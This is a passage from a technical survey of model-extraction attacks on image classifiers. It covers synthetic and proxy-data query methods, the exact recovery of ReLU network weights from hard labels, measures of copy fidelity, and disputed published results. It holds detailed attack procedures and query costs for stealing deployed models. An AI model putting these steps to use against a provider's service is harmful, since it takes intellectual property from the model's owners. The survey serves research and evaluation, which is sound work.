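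Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, avoid the cold start by dropping the generator. Their method, E3, queries the target with ImageNet photographs, drawing more from classes whose names are similar to the target's class names, as measured by a language model. E3 is not data-free, because it uses real photographs, and the attacker must know the target's class names. ImageNet suits CIFAR-10 particularly well because it contains many photographs of dogs, ships and trucks, which are CIFAR-10 classes.

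With 100,000 soft-label queries, E3's copy was 94.37% accurate on CIFAR-10, against 94.97% for the target. Choosing photographs by class name contributed little, because random ImageNet photographs gave a copy only 0.37 points less accurate. Zhu and colleagues also softened the target's probabilities with a high temperature and trained the copy on smaller, cropped images before full-sized ones.

The comparison by Zhu and colleagues includes CloudLeak, which moves real photographs towards the target's boundary by altering them to make the target less certain. CloudLeak's copy was 87.65% accurate after 500,000 queries. Zhu and colleagues point out that the target's answers to such images are often wrong or ambiguous. The comparison shows that an attacker with suitable photographs can make an accurate copy without searching for the boundary. It doesn't prove that boundary queries are worse,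 because the two methods also train their copies differently.

### A pre-trained diffusion model

Thesia and Suthar also use synthetic queries, but they start with a generator that already makes realistic images. Their method, DiMEx, uses Stable Diffusion v1.5, a publicly available diffusion model, and leaves its weights unchanged. The model turns a latent vector, a list of 16,384 numbers, into an image. Searching the full space of latent vectors would take too many queries, so DiMEx searches a much smaller space and uses a fixed random matrix to convert each point in it into a latent vector.

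The search uses Bayesian optimisation, a way of finding high values of a quantity with few measurements. Here the quantity is the entropy of the target's soft label, which is high near a boundary. A statistical model uses the answers received so far to estimate the entropy at untried points and the uncertainty of each estimate. The attacker picks a promising point, makes a cluster of images from slightly different latent vectors around it, and sends them to the target. The attacker then trains the copy on the answers and uses the measured entropy to improve the estimates for the next choice. DiMEx thus looks for inputs that are both realistic and close to the boundary, much as *GAME* recommends.

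Thesia and Suthar compared DiMEx with DFME and with Knockoff Nets, an earlier method that queries the target with real photographs. The table gives the copy's agreement with the target when the service returns hard labels.

| Data set | Queries | DiMEx | DFME | Knockoff Nets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 2,000 | 52.1% | 35.6% | 45.2% |
| SVHN | 10,000 | 81.5% | 75.2% | 68.4% |
| SVHN | 100,000 | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.2% |
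| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 41.5% | 25.1% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 68.9% | 62.3% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | 83.1% | 85.2% | 79.2% |

At 52.1% agreement, the copy still differs from the target on almost half the inputs. The result shows that DiMEx starts faster, but not that it needs fewer queries to make an accurate copy. By 100,000 queries, DiMEx had fallen behind DFME on three of the five data sets tested, including both data sets in the table. It remained well ahead on CIFAR-100, with 59.4% agreement against DFME's 40.0%.

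The role of the boundary search is also unclear. A hard label gives all the probability to one class, so its entropy is always zero and the published search rule can't rank the images. An attacker could instead measure how mixed the labels are within each cluster, but the algorithm doesn't do this. Thesia and Suthar report no test with random images from the same diffusion model, so the early lead may come entirely from the realistic images.

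Thesia and Suthar's figures for DFME are hard to reconcile with other work. They report 85.2% agreement on CIFAR-10 after 100,000 hard labels, whereas Pei and colleagues measured 12.35% accuracy after 250,000. Truong and colleagues needed about 10 million soft-label queries to reach 85% accuracy. Thesia and Suthar's targets had been pre-trained on ImageNet, which may make them easier to copy. But they report no margins of error, and a difference this large needs independent confirmation.

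DiMEx is also "data-free" only in a loose sense. The attacker holds no real examples and every query is synthetic, but Stable Diffusion was trained on a huge collection of pictures from the web, so the attacker uses that data indirectly through the model's weights. This is much more outside data than the computer drawings in DFMS-HL, which Beetham and colleagues already considered incompatible with a data-free attack. Thesia and Suthar cite medical and industrial imaging as fields where an attacker may find no suitable public images. They tested DiMEx only on house numbers, traffic signs and everyday objects, which probably appear many times in Stable Diffusion's training data.

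## Recovering a network exactly from the shape of its boundary

All the attacks on deep networks described so far train a copy to imitate the target model's answers. Cryptographers have developed an alternative that calculates the target's weights without any training, much as Tramèr and colleagues solved equations for the parameters of a logistic model. The goal is a functionally equivalent network, which gives the same answer as the target on every possible input. The method works for ReLU networks because their decision boundaries consist of flat pieces, and the places where these pieces meet depend on the weights.

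### Where the boundary bends

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds the products to a constant, the bias. If the sum is positive, the unit is active and outputs the sum. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. The inputs at which the sum is zero form the unit's switching surface.

While no unit switches, every active unit passes on its sum unchanged and the inactive ones contribute nothing, so the logits are linear functions of the input. Two such functions are equal on a flat surface, so the decision boundary is flat wherever the same units stay active. Where the boundary crosses a switching surface, one unit starts or stops contributing, and the boundary usually bends.

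A classifier in the plane with a single unit shows how this helps an attacker. Let

$$f(x, y) = y - \max(0, x)$$

and let the classifier answer A where $f$ is positive and B where it is negative. For $x$ below 0 the unit is inactive, so $f = y$ and the boundary is the horizontal line $y = 0$. For $x$ above 0, $f = y - x$ and the boundary is the line $y = x$, with slope 1.

An attacker can find the bend from hard labels alone. Binary searches along the vertical lines $x = -2$ and $x = -1$ both find the boundary at height 0, and searches along $x = 1$ and $x = 2$ find it at heights 1 and 2. The two straight pieces through these points meet at (0, 0), so the unit switches there. Suppose the attacker knows that the unit depends only on $x$, with an incoming weight $w$ and an outgoing weight $v$, both positive. The function is then $y - v\max(0, wx)$, and the boundary's slope changes by $vw$ at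 the bend. The measured change is 1, so the attacker learns that $vw = 1$ but can't tell $w = 1$, $v = 1$ from $w = 2$, $v = 0.5$.

If the unit may also depend on $y$, one bend does not determine where it switches. The function $y - \max(0, (x+y)/2)$ gives the same labels everywhere, but its unit switches along the line $x + y = 0$. To rule this function out, the attacker needs a second bend caused by the same unit. If that unit also bent another branch of the boundary at (0, 5), it would have to switch along the line through both bends, $x = 0$.

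### What no answer can settle

Some changes to a network's weights never affect its answers. Besides rescaling a unit's weights, an engineer could reorder the units within a layer, or change the incoming weights of a dead unit (one that is inactive for every input) as long as it stays dead. An attacker who sees only hard labels also can't determine the overall scale of the logits or anything the network adds equally to all of them. The attacker can therefore hope to recover the weights only up to these differences.

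Reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights and bias is different, because it makes the unit active on the opposite side of its switching surface. In the example, the attacker could compensate by adding a term $-x$ that bypasses the unit, since $y - x - \max(0, -x)$ is the same function as $f$. But in an ordinary layered network every input passes through the units, so a wrong sign usually changes the answers. A bend shows where a unit switches but not on which side it is active, so the attacker has to work out the sign separately.

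### With precise numerical outputs

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, compared the problem to breaking a cipher, since in both an attacker chooses inputs, sees the outputs and tries to work out secret numbers. Their attack requires the network's numerical output, which reveals switching surfaces even far from the decision boundary. At (0, 5) in the example, the slope of $f$ in the $x$ direction changes from 0 to −1, although the label is A on both sides.

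The attacker moves along a line through the input space and looks for sudden changes in the output's slope. Measuring each change along every input coordinate gives the weights of the unit that caused it, up to a common factor. Once the attacker has the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input and repeat the procedure on the second.

The largest network in these experiments had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 units and 100,480 parameters. Extracting it took about 3 million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's output never differed from the target's by more than about 0.00000003. Extracting a network with two hidden layers and 4,020 parameters took about 370,000 queries.

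For most deeper networks, this attack had to try combinations of signs, and the number of combinations doubles with each unit added to a layer. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues avoided this search by measuring how fast the output changes on either side of a switching surface, since it tends to change faster on the side where the unit is active. Both methods need outputs with about 64 bits of precision, far more than a service provides when it rounds its probabilities.

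### With hard labels alone

The first attack of this kind to use only hard labels, which Yi Chen and colleagues published in 2024, still had to try every combination of signs and worked on networks with at most four hidden units. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, presented at the EUROCRYPT conference in 2025, replaced the search with measurements of the boundary. They claim that the cost grows only polynomially with the size of the network, meaning no faster than some fixed power of it. The attack collects bends as follows:

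1. The attacker takes two inputs with different labels and finds a boundary point between them by repeated halving.
2. They find a second boundary point nearby and follow the straight line through both. The line stays on the boundary until the boundary bends away from it.
3. On each side of the bend, they measure the direction perpendicular to the flat piece. For a small colour photograph, this takes 3,071 binary searches per piece, one for each input value except a reference value.
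4. They calculate where the two flat pieces meet. This join lies on the switching surface of a single unit.

The attacker must then group the joins by unit. In three dimensions, a join is a line and a switching surface is a plane. Two joins from the same first-layer unit lie in the same plane, whereas two unrelated lines almost never do. If two joins fit in one plane, the attacker concludes that the same unit caused both. The direction perpendicular to that plane gives the unit's weights, except for their scale and sign. The same test works in 3,072 dimensions.

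Joins from deeper layers need one more step. The switching surface of a second-layer unit is bent in the input space, because first-layer units switch along it, but it is flat in the space of the first layer's outputs. Once the attacker has recovered the first layer, including its signs, they can translate every remaining join into those outputs and group the joins as before. They repeat this for each later layer.

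To find a unit's sign, the attacker starts at one of its bends and moves along the boundary in both directions. On the side where the unit is active, its changing output tends to push units in later layers towards their switching surfaces, so the next bend from a later layer usually comes sooner. In experiments with access to the network's internals, Carlini and colleagues found that this held at 96% of bends for an average second-layer unit and 82% for an average third-layer unit, but at only 59% for the worst unit. The attacker therefore takes a majority vote over at least 100 bends per unit in the first and last hidden layers and 1,000 in the middle ones.

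They tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 hidden units in four layers and 935,370 parameters. An exhaustive search for the signs in one of its wider layers would have had to cover $2^{256}$ combinations. The new method recovered every sign correctly and most weights to at least 18 bits of precision. On a 256-core machine, recovering the weights without their signs took about 16 hours, and recovering the signs would take an estimated 8.5 hours.

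This experiment tested the attack's parts without running the complete attack. The software calculated the boundary's directions from the target's weights instead of measuring them with queries, and it attacked each layer as if the earlier ones had been recovered perfectly. The 16 hours also exclude the grouping step, which would have added weeks.

### Units that never switch

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute the claim that the attack is polynomial. A unit that is active for every input never bends the boundary, so the attacker can't find its weights from bends. Unlike a dead unit, it affects every later layer, and leaving it out introduces errors that stop the attack. Other units switch so rarely that an attacker might never see it happen. In trained networks, the number of queries needed to see some units switch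 grew exponentially with depth.

Their solution relies on the fact that an always-active unit behaves like a linear function. Its weights therefore combine with those of the next layer, and the attacker can infer the combined effect from bends that the next layer causes. The recovered network gives the same answers as the target as long as these units stay active and the dead ones stay inactive. This makes the attack more practical, but a rare input that switches one of these units could get a different answer.

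### Faster grouping

Grouping bends by unit was the slowest step because the original test compared a large set of directions for each pair of bends. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) reduced this set to the four directions perpendicular to the flat pieces on either side of the two bends. When a unit switches, the perpendicular direction changes by a multiple of that unit's weights. The two directions at each bend therefore span a plane that contains the unit's weights, and if the same unit caused both bends, the two planes share a line.

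In a second, even faster test, the attacker takes one perpendicular direction at a bend and subtracts the part of it that points along the other. In the example, subtracting the part of (−1, 1) that points along (0, 1) leaves (−1, 0), which is parallel to the unit's weights of 1 on $x$ and 0 on $y$. Normally the result is only approximately parallel to the weights, but under simplifying assumptions the approximation improves as the number of inputs to the layer grows. Two bends caused by the same unit therefore give nearly parallel results.

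On 2,000 bends from the CIFAR-10 network, the second test took about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the original test. The second test is less reliable in narrow layers, where Chen and colleagues use the test on four directions instead. They also attacked LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. Convolutional layers apply the same few weights at many positions in an image, so bends caused by different units provide information about the same weights.

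### A complete attack on small trained networks

*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) removed the need for boundary walks. On the active side of a bend, the perpendicular direction includes the unit's own weights, so it tends to line up with them more closely than on the inactive side. In the example, the cosine of the angle between the unit's weights and the perpendicular direction is 0 for $x$ below 0 and −0.71 for $x$ above 0, which suggests that the unit is active on the right. A single bend can be misleading because other active units may happen to point the same way, so the attacker compares the two sides over many bends, after correcting for directions in which the layer's units tend to point.

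This takes no extra queries, since the attacker has already measured these directions. On a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 units, 50 bends per unit were enough to find 506 of 510 signs in the second to fifth layers. Walking along the boundary from the same bends found 337 of them. Both methods used error-free measurements, which a real attacker would not have.

To complete the attack, Ito and colleagues also had to deal with false groups and missing weights. Bends caused by a later layer can pass the test for the current layer, so the attacker checks whether the supposed switching surface also bends the boundary elsewhere. A weight can be missing if the sending unit is always inactive when the receiving unit switches. The attacker then searches for a rare bend where the sending unit is active, or infers the weight from the next layer.

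The table shows what the two 2026 papers recovered using only hard labels. All the target networks except LeNet-5 were digit or clothing classifiers. The times in the last two rows don't include collecting the bends.

| Attack | Target network | Recovered | Queries | Running time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | 64 inputs, four hidden layers of 64 units | First layer, without signs | 21 million | 3 minutes |
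| Chen and colleagues | Same network | Second layer, without signs | 1.8 billion | 4.2 hours |
| Chen and colleagues | Same network | 26 of 64 units in the third layer, without signs | 4.9 billion | 6.6 hours |
| Chen and colleagues | LeNet-5 | Both convolutional layers | 2.1 billion | 12.7 hours |
| Ito and colleagues | 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 16 units | All layers | 5.3 billion | 2 to 4 minutes |
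| Ito and colleagues | 784 inputs, six hidden layers of 16 units | All layers | 106 billion | 47 to 66 minutes, plus the time for signs |

"All layers" excludes dead units and those active on at most 1% of random inputs. Ito and colleagues believe theirs is the first complete hard-label attack on trained deep networks. They say an updated version of the 2024 attack also ran from start to finish, but on an artificial network whose weights were chosen in a way that made the signs easier to find.

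Chen and colleagues also returned to the CIFAR-10 network with 935,370 parameters. They recovered all 256 units of its first layer and 238 of the 256 in its second, again without signs. A real attack would need more than the reported 7 million queries, because the software used the target's weights to find the 100,000 bends. Measuring both directions at every bend would take about 600 million binary searches, or 25 billion queries at 40 queries per search.

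### Compared with a learned copy

In principle, if an attacker recovers every unit precisely enough, the copy is guaranteed to agree with the target, even on inputs unlike any that either model has seen. A learned copy has no such guarantee, only a measured rate of agreement on some test set. In practice, the complete hard-label attack has also been evaluated by measuring agreement. Ito and colleagues report between 98.5% and 100% agreement on 100,000 inputs of random noise. This result may not hold for images of digits or clothing, because a unit that noise almost never activates may matter for real images.

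The exact attacks cover far fewer kinds of network. They generally assume that the attacker knows the number of layers and units, whereas DFME copied a deep residual network with a shallower one. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) have begun to address unknown designs. The geometric argument also depends on the boundary being made of flat pieces, so it doesn't apply directly to networks with smooth activation functions, though Chen and colleagues cite newer attacks on some of these.

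Numerical precision may be the greatest practical obstacle. Hard-label attacks can work with imprecise answers, but they need precise inputs because the attacker has to locate the boundary to many binary digits. Small errors in one layer also make the next harder to recover. All these papers let the attacker send any real numbers, but an ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a binary search on one value has to stop after about eight steps. Carlini and colleagues also drew the starting points for their sign tests from values between −5 and 5, although the network had been trained on pixel values between 0 and 1. A service that accepts only image files would reject such inputs.

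Query counts depend heavily on what the service returns. With precise numerical outputs, 3 million queries produced an almost perfect copy of a 100,480-parameter network. DFME normally uses 20 million to train an imperfect copy of a much larger network. With hard labels, the complete attack used 5.3 billion queries on a network with about 13,500 parameters. At 64 bits each, those parameters take up about 870,000 bits, which 260,000 ten-class labels could supply if each label were as informative as possible. The attack used about 20,000 times as many because each bend required about 265,000 queries, mostly to measure directions in 784 dimensions. By comparison, DisGUIDE used 8 million queries to train its copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier.

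The networks in these demonstrations are still far from those that companies deploy. The largest one in the complete hard-label attack had about 14,000 parameters. Even the CIFAR-10 network that researchers attacked with partial access to its internals was 52% accurate, while Carlini and colleagues cite a modern image classifier that reaches 99.5% on the same data.

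## How closely a copy matches the target model

Exact recovery succeeds when the copy gives the target model's answer on every possible input. A trained copy only comes close, and different ways of measuring how close can give very different impressions. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers on copying image classifiers. It names three common measures, none of which appears in all 47 papers: the copy's accuracy, its agreement with the target, and the share of adversarial examples made with the copy that also fool the target.

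### Accuracy ratio

The accuracy ratio, the copy's accuracy divided by the target's, makes results comparable across data sets of different difficulty, but it doesn't show how many more mistakes the copy makes. On CIFAR-10, DFME's copy is 88.1% accurate and its target 95.5%, a ratio of 0.92, yet the copy makes 2.6 times as many errors (11.9% against 4.5%).

The ratio also rises if the target is less accurate. After 30 million queries, DFME and MAZE produced almost equally accurate copies, but MAZE's ratio was higher (0.97 versus 0.94) because its target was less accurate.

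The ratio suits an attacker who only wants a working classifier. Kariyappa and colleagues state this goal as the highest possible accuracy on a test set. *Data-Free Model Extraction* instead defines success as the lowest possible probability that the copy and target give different labels, but it reports accuracy on the true labels, which doesn't measure that probability.

### Agreement on test data

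Agreement is the share of test inputs on which the two models give the same label. Suppose a target model is 95% accurate and a copy is 93% accurate on 1,000 test inputs, so that the target makes 50 errors and the copy 70. The number of inputs on which they differ depends on how those errors overlap:

| How the errors overlap | Inputs with different labels | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The copy repeats all 50 of the target's errors, with the same wrong labels | 20 | 98% |
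| The copy errs on the same 50 inputs but gives other wrong labels | 70 | 93% |
| The errors are statistically independent | 113 to 117 | About 88.5% |
| The models never err on the same input | 120 | 88% |

The accuracy ratio is 0.98 in every row, but the copy reproduces all of the target's mistakes in the first row and none in the last. So an accuracy ratio near 1 doesn't show that the attacker has recovered the target's boundary, because a copy can learn the task well and still have a different boundary.

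Agreement of 88% or 90% can also exaggerate how closely a copy matches the target, since two good classifiers trained separately on the same task will agree on most inputs because both are usually right. A fair baseline is the agreement between the target and a model of similar accuracy trained without the target's answers. Agreement on only the inputs that the target gets wrong would be even more informative, since it would be 100% in the first row of the table and zero in the last.

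High accuracy alone also raises agreement, because two models that are usually right will usually give the same answer. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, 2025) found that attackers obtain higher-fidelity copies of better-performing targets. It is therefore hard to compare attacks by agreement, or by accuracy ratio, when their targets differ in quality.

Jagielski and colleagues found that repeated training runs don't produce identical models, even if the only randomness comes from the graphics processor's arithmetic. They conclude that an attack based on training can't reach perfect fidelity. However, the copy produced by their exact attack on a small network agreed with the target on every test input.

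Even perfect agreement between the copy and the target model holds only for the inputs tested. *SNIFF* (2020), a paper on reverse engineering networks by causing hardware faults, restates the formal definition, in which fidelity also depends on the chosen measure of similarity.

### Agreement near the boundary

Most test images lie well inside a class, where even a crude copy usually matches the target. Comparing the models only on inputs near the target's boundary is a stricter test. In the plane example, the target's boundary is $x_1 + x_2 = 3$ and the copy's is $x_1 + x_2 = 3.2$. If inputs are spread evenly over the square where both features lie between 0 and 4, the strip between the two lines covers 3.9% of the square, so the models agree on 96.1% of inputs. Among inputs whose features add up to between 2.8 and 3.2, they agree on only 48%.

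That second number depends heavily on the width of the band. If the band runs from 2 to 4 instead, agreement rises to 90%. A figure for agreement "near the boundary" therefore means little unless the researcher says how near. For a neural network, the researcher can select the test images on which the target's two highest probabilities differ by less than a stated amount.

Few real images may count as near the boundary. If only 200 do, an agreement rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. A researcher could generate more inputs near the boundary, but the result may then describe inputs that no user will ever submit.

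### Distance between probabilities

If the target returns soft labels, a researcher can also average the difference between the two models' probabilities, using the KL divergence, the $\ell_1$ distance or the difference in the probability of one class. This shows whether the copy is as confident as the target, which agreement doesn't measure.

A copy's probabilities can be close to the target's even where the labels differ, and further away where the labels match. At (1.55, 1.55), the target in the plane gives A a probability of 0.525 and the copy with the boundary at 3.2 gives it 0.475, so the labels differ although the probabilities are only 0.05 apart. The classifier with logits ten times as large differs from the target by 0.27 at (2, 2), but it has the same boundary as the target, so it is the better copy for an attacker who wants the boundary.

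### Whether adversarial examples transfer

The transfer rate measures how useful the copy is for preparing attacks on the target. A researcher alters each test image slightly until the copy changes its label, then sends the altered images to the target. The transfer rate is the share of these images that also change the target's label. Oliynyk and colleagues consider it a valid measure of how similar two models are near their boundaries, but think it cannot yet be used to compare results between papers.

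The transfer rate depends on how the researcher makes the adversarial examples. Oliynyk and colleagues found 12 papers that reported transfer rates. Most used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel in a single step, or projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps, or both. The largest change allowed to a pixel ranged from 0.01 to 0.9. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 is enough to turn any photograph into a uniform grey rectangle. The target would then misclassify most of the images no matter how poor the copy was. Oliynyk and colleagues warn that such differences may affect the rate more than the extraction method does.

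Transfer rates also tend to be higher when the copy and the target have the same architecture, so part of a high rate may come from the similar design rather than the target's answers. A model trained without those answers would again provide a baseline. A copy made only for transfer may do poorly at the target's task, so Oliynyk and colleagues excluded papers that measured only transfer from their review.

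### Accuracy as a function of queries

A final score doesn't show how quickly the attack reached it. On CIFAR-10, the copy that Nguyen and colleagues trained with MetaDFME reached 75% accuracy after about 2 million queries, and the next 8 million added only about 10 percentage points. For an attacker who can make few queries, accuracy early in the attack matters more than the final accuracy.

A curve of accuracy against queries from a single run is easy to misread, because DFME cuts the copy's learning rate after 10%, 30% and 50% of the planned run. After 5 million queries of a 20-million-query run, it has made only one cut, while a run planned for 5 million would have made all three. The accuracy at that point is therefore not what an attacker with a budget of 5 million queries would get. Separate runs for each query budget give a better estimate but take far more computing.

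Oliynyk and colleagues also distinguish the query budget, which is the maximum number of queries an attacker can send, from the number an attack needs. If the copy's accuracy levels off halfway through a budget of 30 million queries, the attack needed about 15 million. Papers often use the two terms interchangeably, so a large published figure may only be the number of queries at which the researchers chose to stop.

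Raw query counts also don't reflect how hard the target is to copy. To adjust for this, researchers can divide the number of queries by the number of images in the target's training set or by the number of parameters in the target. For example, CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so DFME's 20 million queries amount to 400 per image. Neither adjustment has become standard.

### Why published scores disagree

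Several groups have rerun earlier attacks and measured much lower accuracy than the original papers report. The table gives the copy's accuracy, with the number of queries in brackets.

| Attack | Data set | Original result | Later result | Rerun by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAZE | CIFAR-10 | 89.85% (30 million) | 45.6% (20 million) | Truong and colleagues |
| MAZE | SVHN | 93.85% (5 million) | 91.1% (2 million) | Truong and colleagues |
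| DFME | CIFAR-10 | 88.1% (20 million), 89.9% (30 million) | 59.09% (30 million) | Nguyen and colleagues |
| DFME | SVHN | 95.2% (2 million) | 86.25% (4 million) | Nguyen and colleagues |
| DisGUIDE | CIFAR-10 | 87.93% (8 million) | 81.82% (10 million) | Nguyen and colleagues |
| DisGUIDE | CIFAR-100 | 62.04% (10 million) | 50.21% (10 million) | Nguyen and colleagues |

Truong and colleagues rebuilt MAZE from the paper because its authors declined to share their code. They also attacked a different target and used fewer queries. MAZE's low score in their CIFAR-10 test could mean that it works less well than reported, suits some networks better than others, or depends on a detail the paper left out. A later version of the MAZE paper, from October 2022, links to public code, so other researchers can now check these explanations.

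The dispute over DFME is harder to explain by the choice of networks, at least on CIFAR-10. Nguyen and colleagues used the same target and copy designs as the original paper, and their target was almost exactly as accurate, yet their copy's accuracy was 31 points lower with the same 30 million queries. On SVHN they attacked a much simpler network, so those two results aren't comparable. The training settings may have differed. Nguyen and colleagues list an initial learning rate of 0.1 for the generator and give no separate value for DFME, which originally used 0.0005. If the rerun used the higher rate, that alone might have made the training fail. But their DFME result on CIFAR-100, 24.26%, is close to the 26.46% in Beetham and colleagues' comparison, so their version was not obviously faulty.

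Another possible cause is the scale of the pixel values. DFME, DisGUIDE and MetaDFME all use a generator whose last operation limits every value to between −1 and 1. According to Nguyen and colleagues, DisGUIDE trained its target on images scaled to that same range but did not report this. If a target had instead been trained on values between −2 and 2, the generator could produce only the middle half of each pixel's range, so it could not produce images with the full contrast of the training data.

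Nguyen and colleagues argue that an attacker can rarely know the target's exact input range, so they left the target's data unscaled in all their experiments. This may have lowered their results for both DFME and DisGUIDE. Their argument is strongest for a service that accepts raw numbers. If the service accepts ordinary image files, matching ranges are a reasonable assumption, because the attacker can convert the generator's output to the usual colour values from 0 to 255 and the service will rescale them as its own model requires.

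It is still unclear which figures are right. To find out, someone would have to run the original code for each attack against the same target models, with and without the scaling, and repeat each run several times.

### Tuning and stopping

Published query counts usually cover one successful run. Researchers may have tried many other settings to find good ones for that run. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their query budgets leave out the queries used in this search, and that in preliminary experiments the copy's accuracy could be sensitive to the settings.

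Leaving out these queries understates the number of queries data-free attacks need relative to attacks that use a fixed collection of images. When Truong and colleagues trained copies on real images from other data sets, they searched over four temperatures and two learning-rate schedules. An attacker can test all eight combinations on the same stored answers without sending another query. In DFME, the queries depend on the training so far, so every new setting needs new answers. Eight full runs would take 160 million queries instead of 20 million for one.

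An attacker could tune the method on their own classifier without querying the target, but the settings might not work as well there, since even the best number of directions in MAZE varied from one data set to another.

Tuning also requires a way to tell which run was best, and a data-free attacker has no real test images for this. Without them, the attacker also can't pick the best stopping point when accuracy oscillates within a run. Reporting the highest accuracy during a run therefore assumes a choice the attacker couldn't have made. Nguyen and colleagues instead report the accuracy when the query budget runs out. More queries don't always improve accuracy. In their run of DFME on MNIST, average accuracy fell from 58.92% in the third quarter of the budget to 56.51% in the last.

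Accuracy at a fixed end point still depends partly on chance. Nguyen and colleagues' average accuracy for DisGUIDE over the last quarter of the budget on CIFAR-10 has a 95% confidence interval of ±0.73 points. They tested the copy every 200 rounds, or about 50 times per quarter. If they used the standard formula for the interval, single readings typically differed from the average by about 2.6 points. The corresponding figure for MetaDFME is about 1.3 points. Neither figure shows how much the result would change if the whole attack were repeated from different random weights.

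### What a credible result should state

The review by Oliynyk and colleagues shows that papers often omit the information needed to compare attacks. Few of the 47 papers stated what they assumed about the attacker, and some didn't keep to those assumptions in their experiments. Only seven mentioned whether the target started from pre-trained weights, and 29 didn't say whether the copy did. Forty-five tested on CIFAR-10, MNIST or FashionMNIST, while only eight used CIFAR-100.

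Oliynyk and colleagues sorted the attacks into 24 groups by the attacker's data, whether the copy has the target's architecture, and what the target returns. A quarter of the groups contain no papers, and the largest contains at most 11. The researchers consider comparisons fair only within a group, so most of the attacks can't be ranked against one another. Even within a group, the attackers may have different advantages. The data-free category, for example, includes methods whose generator learned from real images, as long as the copy trained only on synthetic ones.

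Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that, before the experiment, researchers state what the attacker knows and can do, and choose earlier attacks with the same assumptions as baselines. Researchers should use either the same target model as those attacks or one that performs about as well, and check whether the attacker's images overlap with the target's training or test data. If the attack uses the target's answers to choose among copies, those queries should count towards the budget. Researchers should then report the copy's accuracy and its agreement with the target together, on an unmodified test set, and measure what each new component contributes by removing it. Oliynyk and colleagues also ask for public code, tests against current defences and published negative results.

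Not every paper can do all of this. Taken together with the disputes over MAZE, DFME and DisGUIDE, the recommendations suggest a minimum that a reader should expect from any claim to have copied a classifier:

- the attacker's data and pre-trained models, the form of the target's answers, and the input range it accepts
- the target's design and its accuracy
- the copy's accuracy and its agreement with the target on the same real test images, at a stopping point that the attacker could have chosen
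- the total number of queries, including those for gradient estimation, validation and tuning, or a plain statement that the total leaves some of them out
- the variation between several complete runs

A claim to have recovered the boundary also needs either the rate at which the copy and the target agree on inputs within a stated distance of the boundary, or a transfer rate. The transfer rate should be reported with the method used, the size of the changes to the inputs, and a baseline from a model that never saw the target's answers.

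## What the attacker must already know, and what a copy costs

An attacker who starts with suitable images can make an accurate copy with few queries, while one without any may need millions. Researchers disagree about whether the target model's answers reveal where the decision boundary runs or only label the attacker's images, which human workers could do for a fee. Which is true affects how much a provider should worry about copying.

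### Knockoff Nets and proxy data

In-distribution data consists of inputs like those in the target model's training set. Proxy data consists of real inputs from another source. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) showed that an attacker can copy a classifier using proxy data alone. Their attacker doesn't know the target's design, its training data or even what its classes mean. The attacker sends the target photographs from a different collection and trains a copy on the probabilities it returns. The copies performed well even when their architecture differed from the target's, and the paper reports that a reasonable copy of an image-analysis service could cost as little as $30.

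*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes an attacker who still has some advantages. The service always returns every probability, the attacker has unlimited memory and computing power, and the copy starts from a publicly available pre-trained network. A survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), reports that the attack worked across different architectures as long as the target and the copy both used pre-trained networks. Such a network can already tell many kinds of objects apart, so it has less to learn from the target's answers.

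In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong and colleagues tested how closely proxy data must resemble the target's training data. They attacked a CIFAR-10 model and an SVHN model with several image collections, using at most 50,000 different images from each, and included random noise as a control. The table gives each copy's accuracy.

| Queries | CIFAR-10 target (95.5% accurate) | SVHN target (96.2% accurate) |
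| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | Not tested |
| SVHN | 66.6% | 96.3% |
| SVHN, five of the ten digits only | Not tested | 96.1% |
| MNIST | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random noise | 10.0% | 84.1% |

CIFAR-100 worked well against the CIFAR-10 model partly because both collections come from the same larger set of images. The results for SVHN and MNIST are the best Truong and colleagues got with any of their training settings. They also blended CIFAR-10 images with SVHN or MNIST images, and the copy became less accurate as the CIFAR-10 share fell.

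The SVHN model was far easier to copy. Photographs of animals and vehicles worked almost as well as house numbers, and the attacker didn't need images of all ten digits. Truong and colleagues suggest this is because recognising digits is a simpler task. For harder tasks, they suspect copying a model with good proxy data may cost nearly as much as training one from scratch.

### The labelling-oracle argument

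Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, develop that suspicion into a general argument. A labelling oracle is anything that returns a label for whatever input it receives, and they argue that a target model usually gives an attacker little more than that. Their argument concerns attackers who want an accurate classifier, not those who want to reproduce the target's mistakes. It has six steps:

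1. Copying is worthwhile only if it costs less than building a classifier, which means collecting data, labelling it and training.
2. The attacker needs to match the target only on real inputs. A complex model's boundary in one place doesn't necessarily reveal its boundary elsewhere, so queries unlike real inputs may be wasted.
3. An attacker who can't tell which inputs are realistic has to search the whole input space, which takes a very large number of queries.
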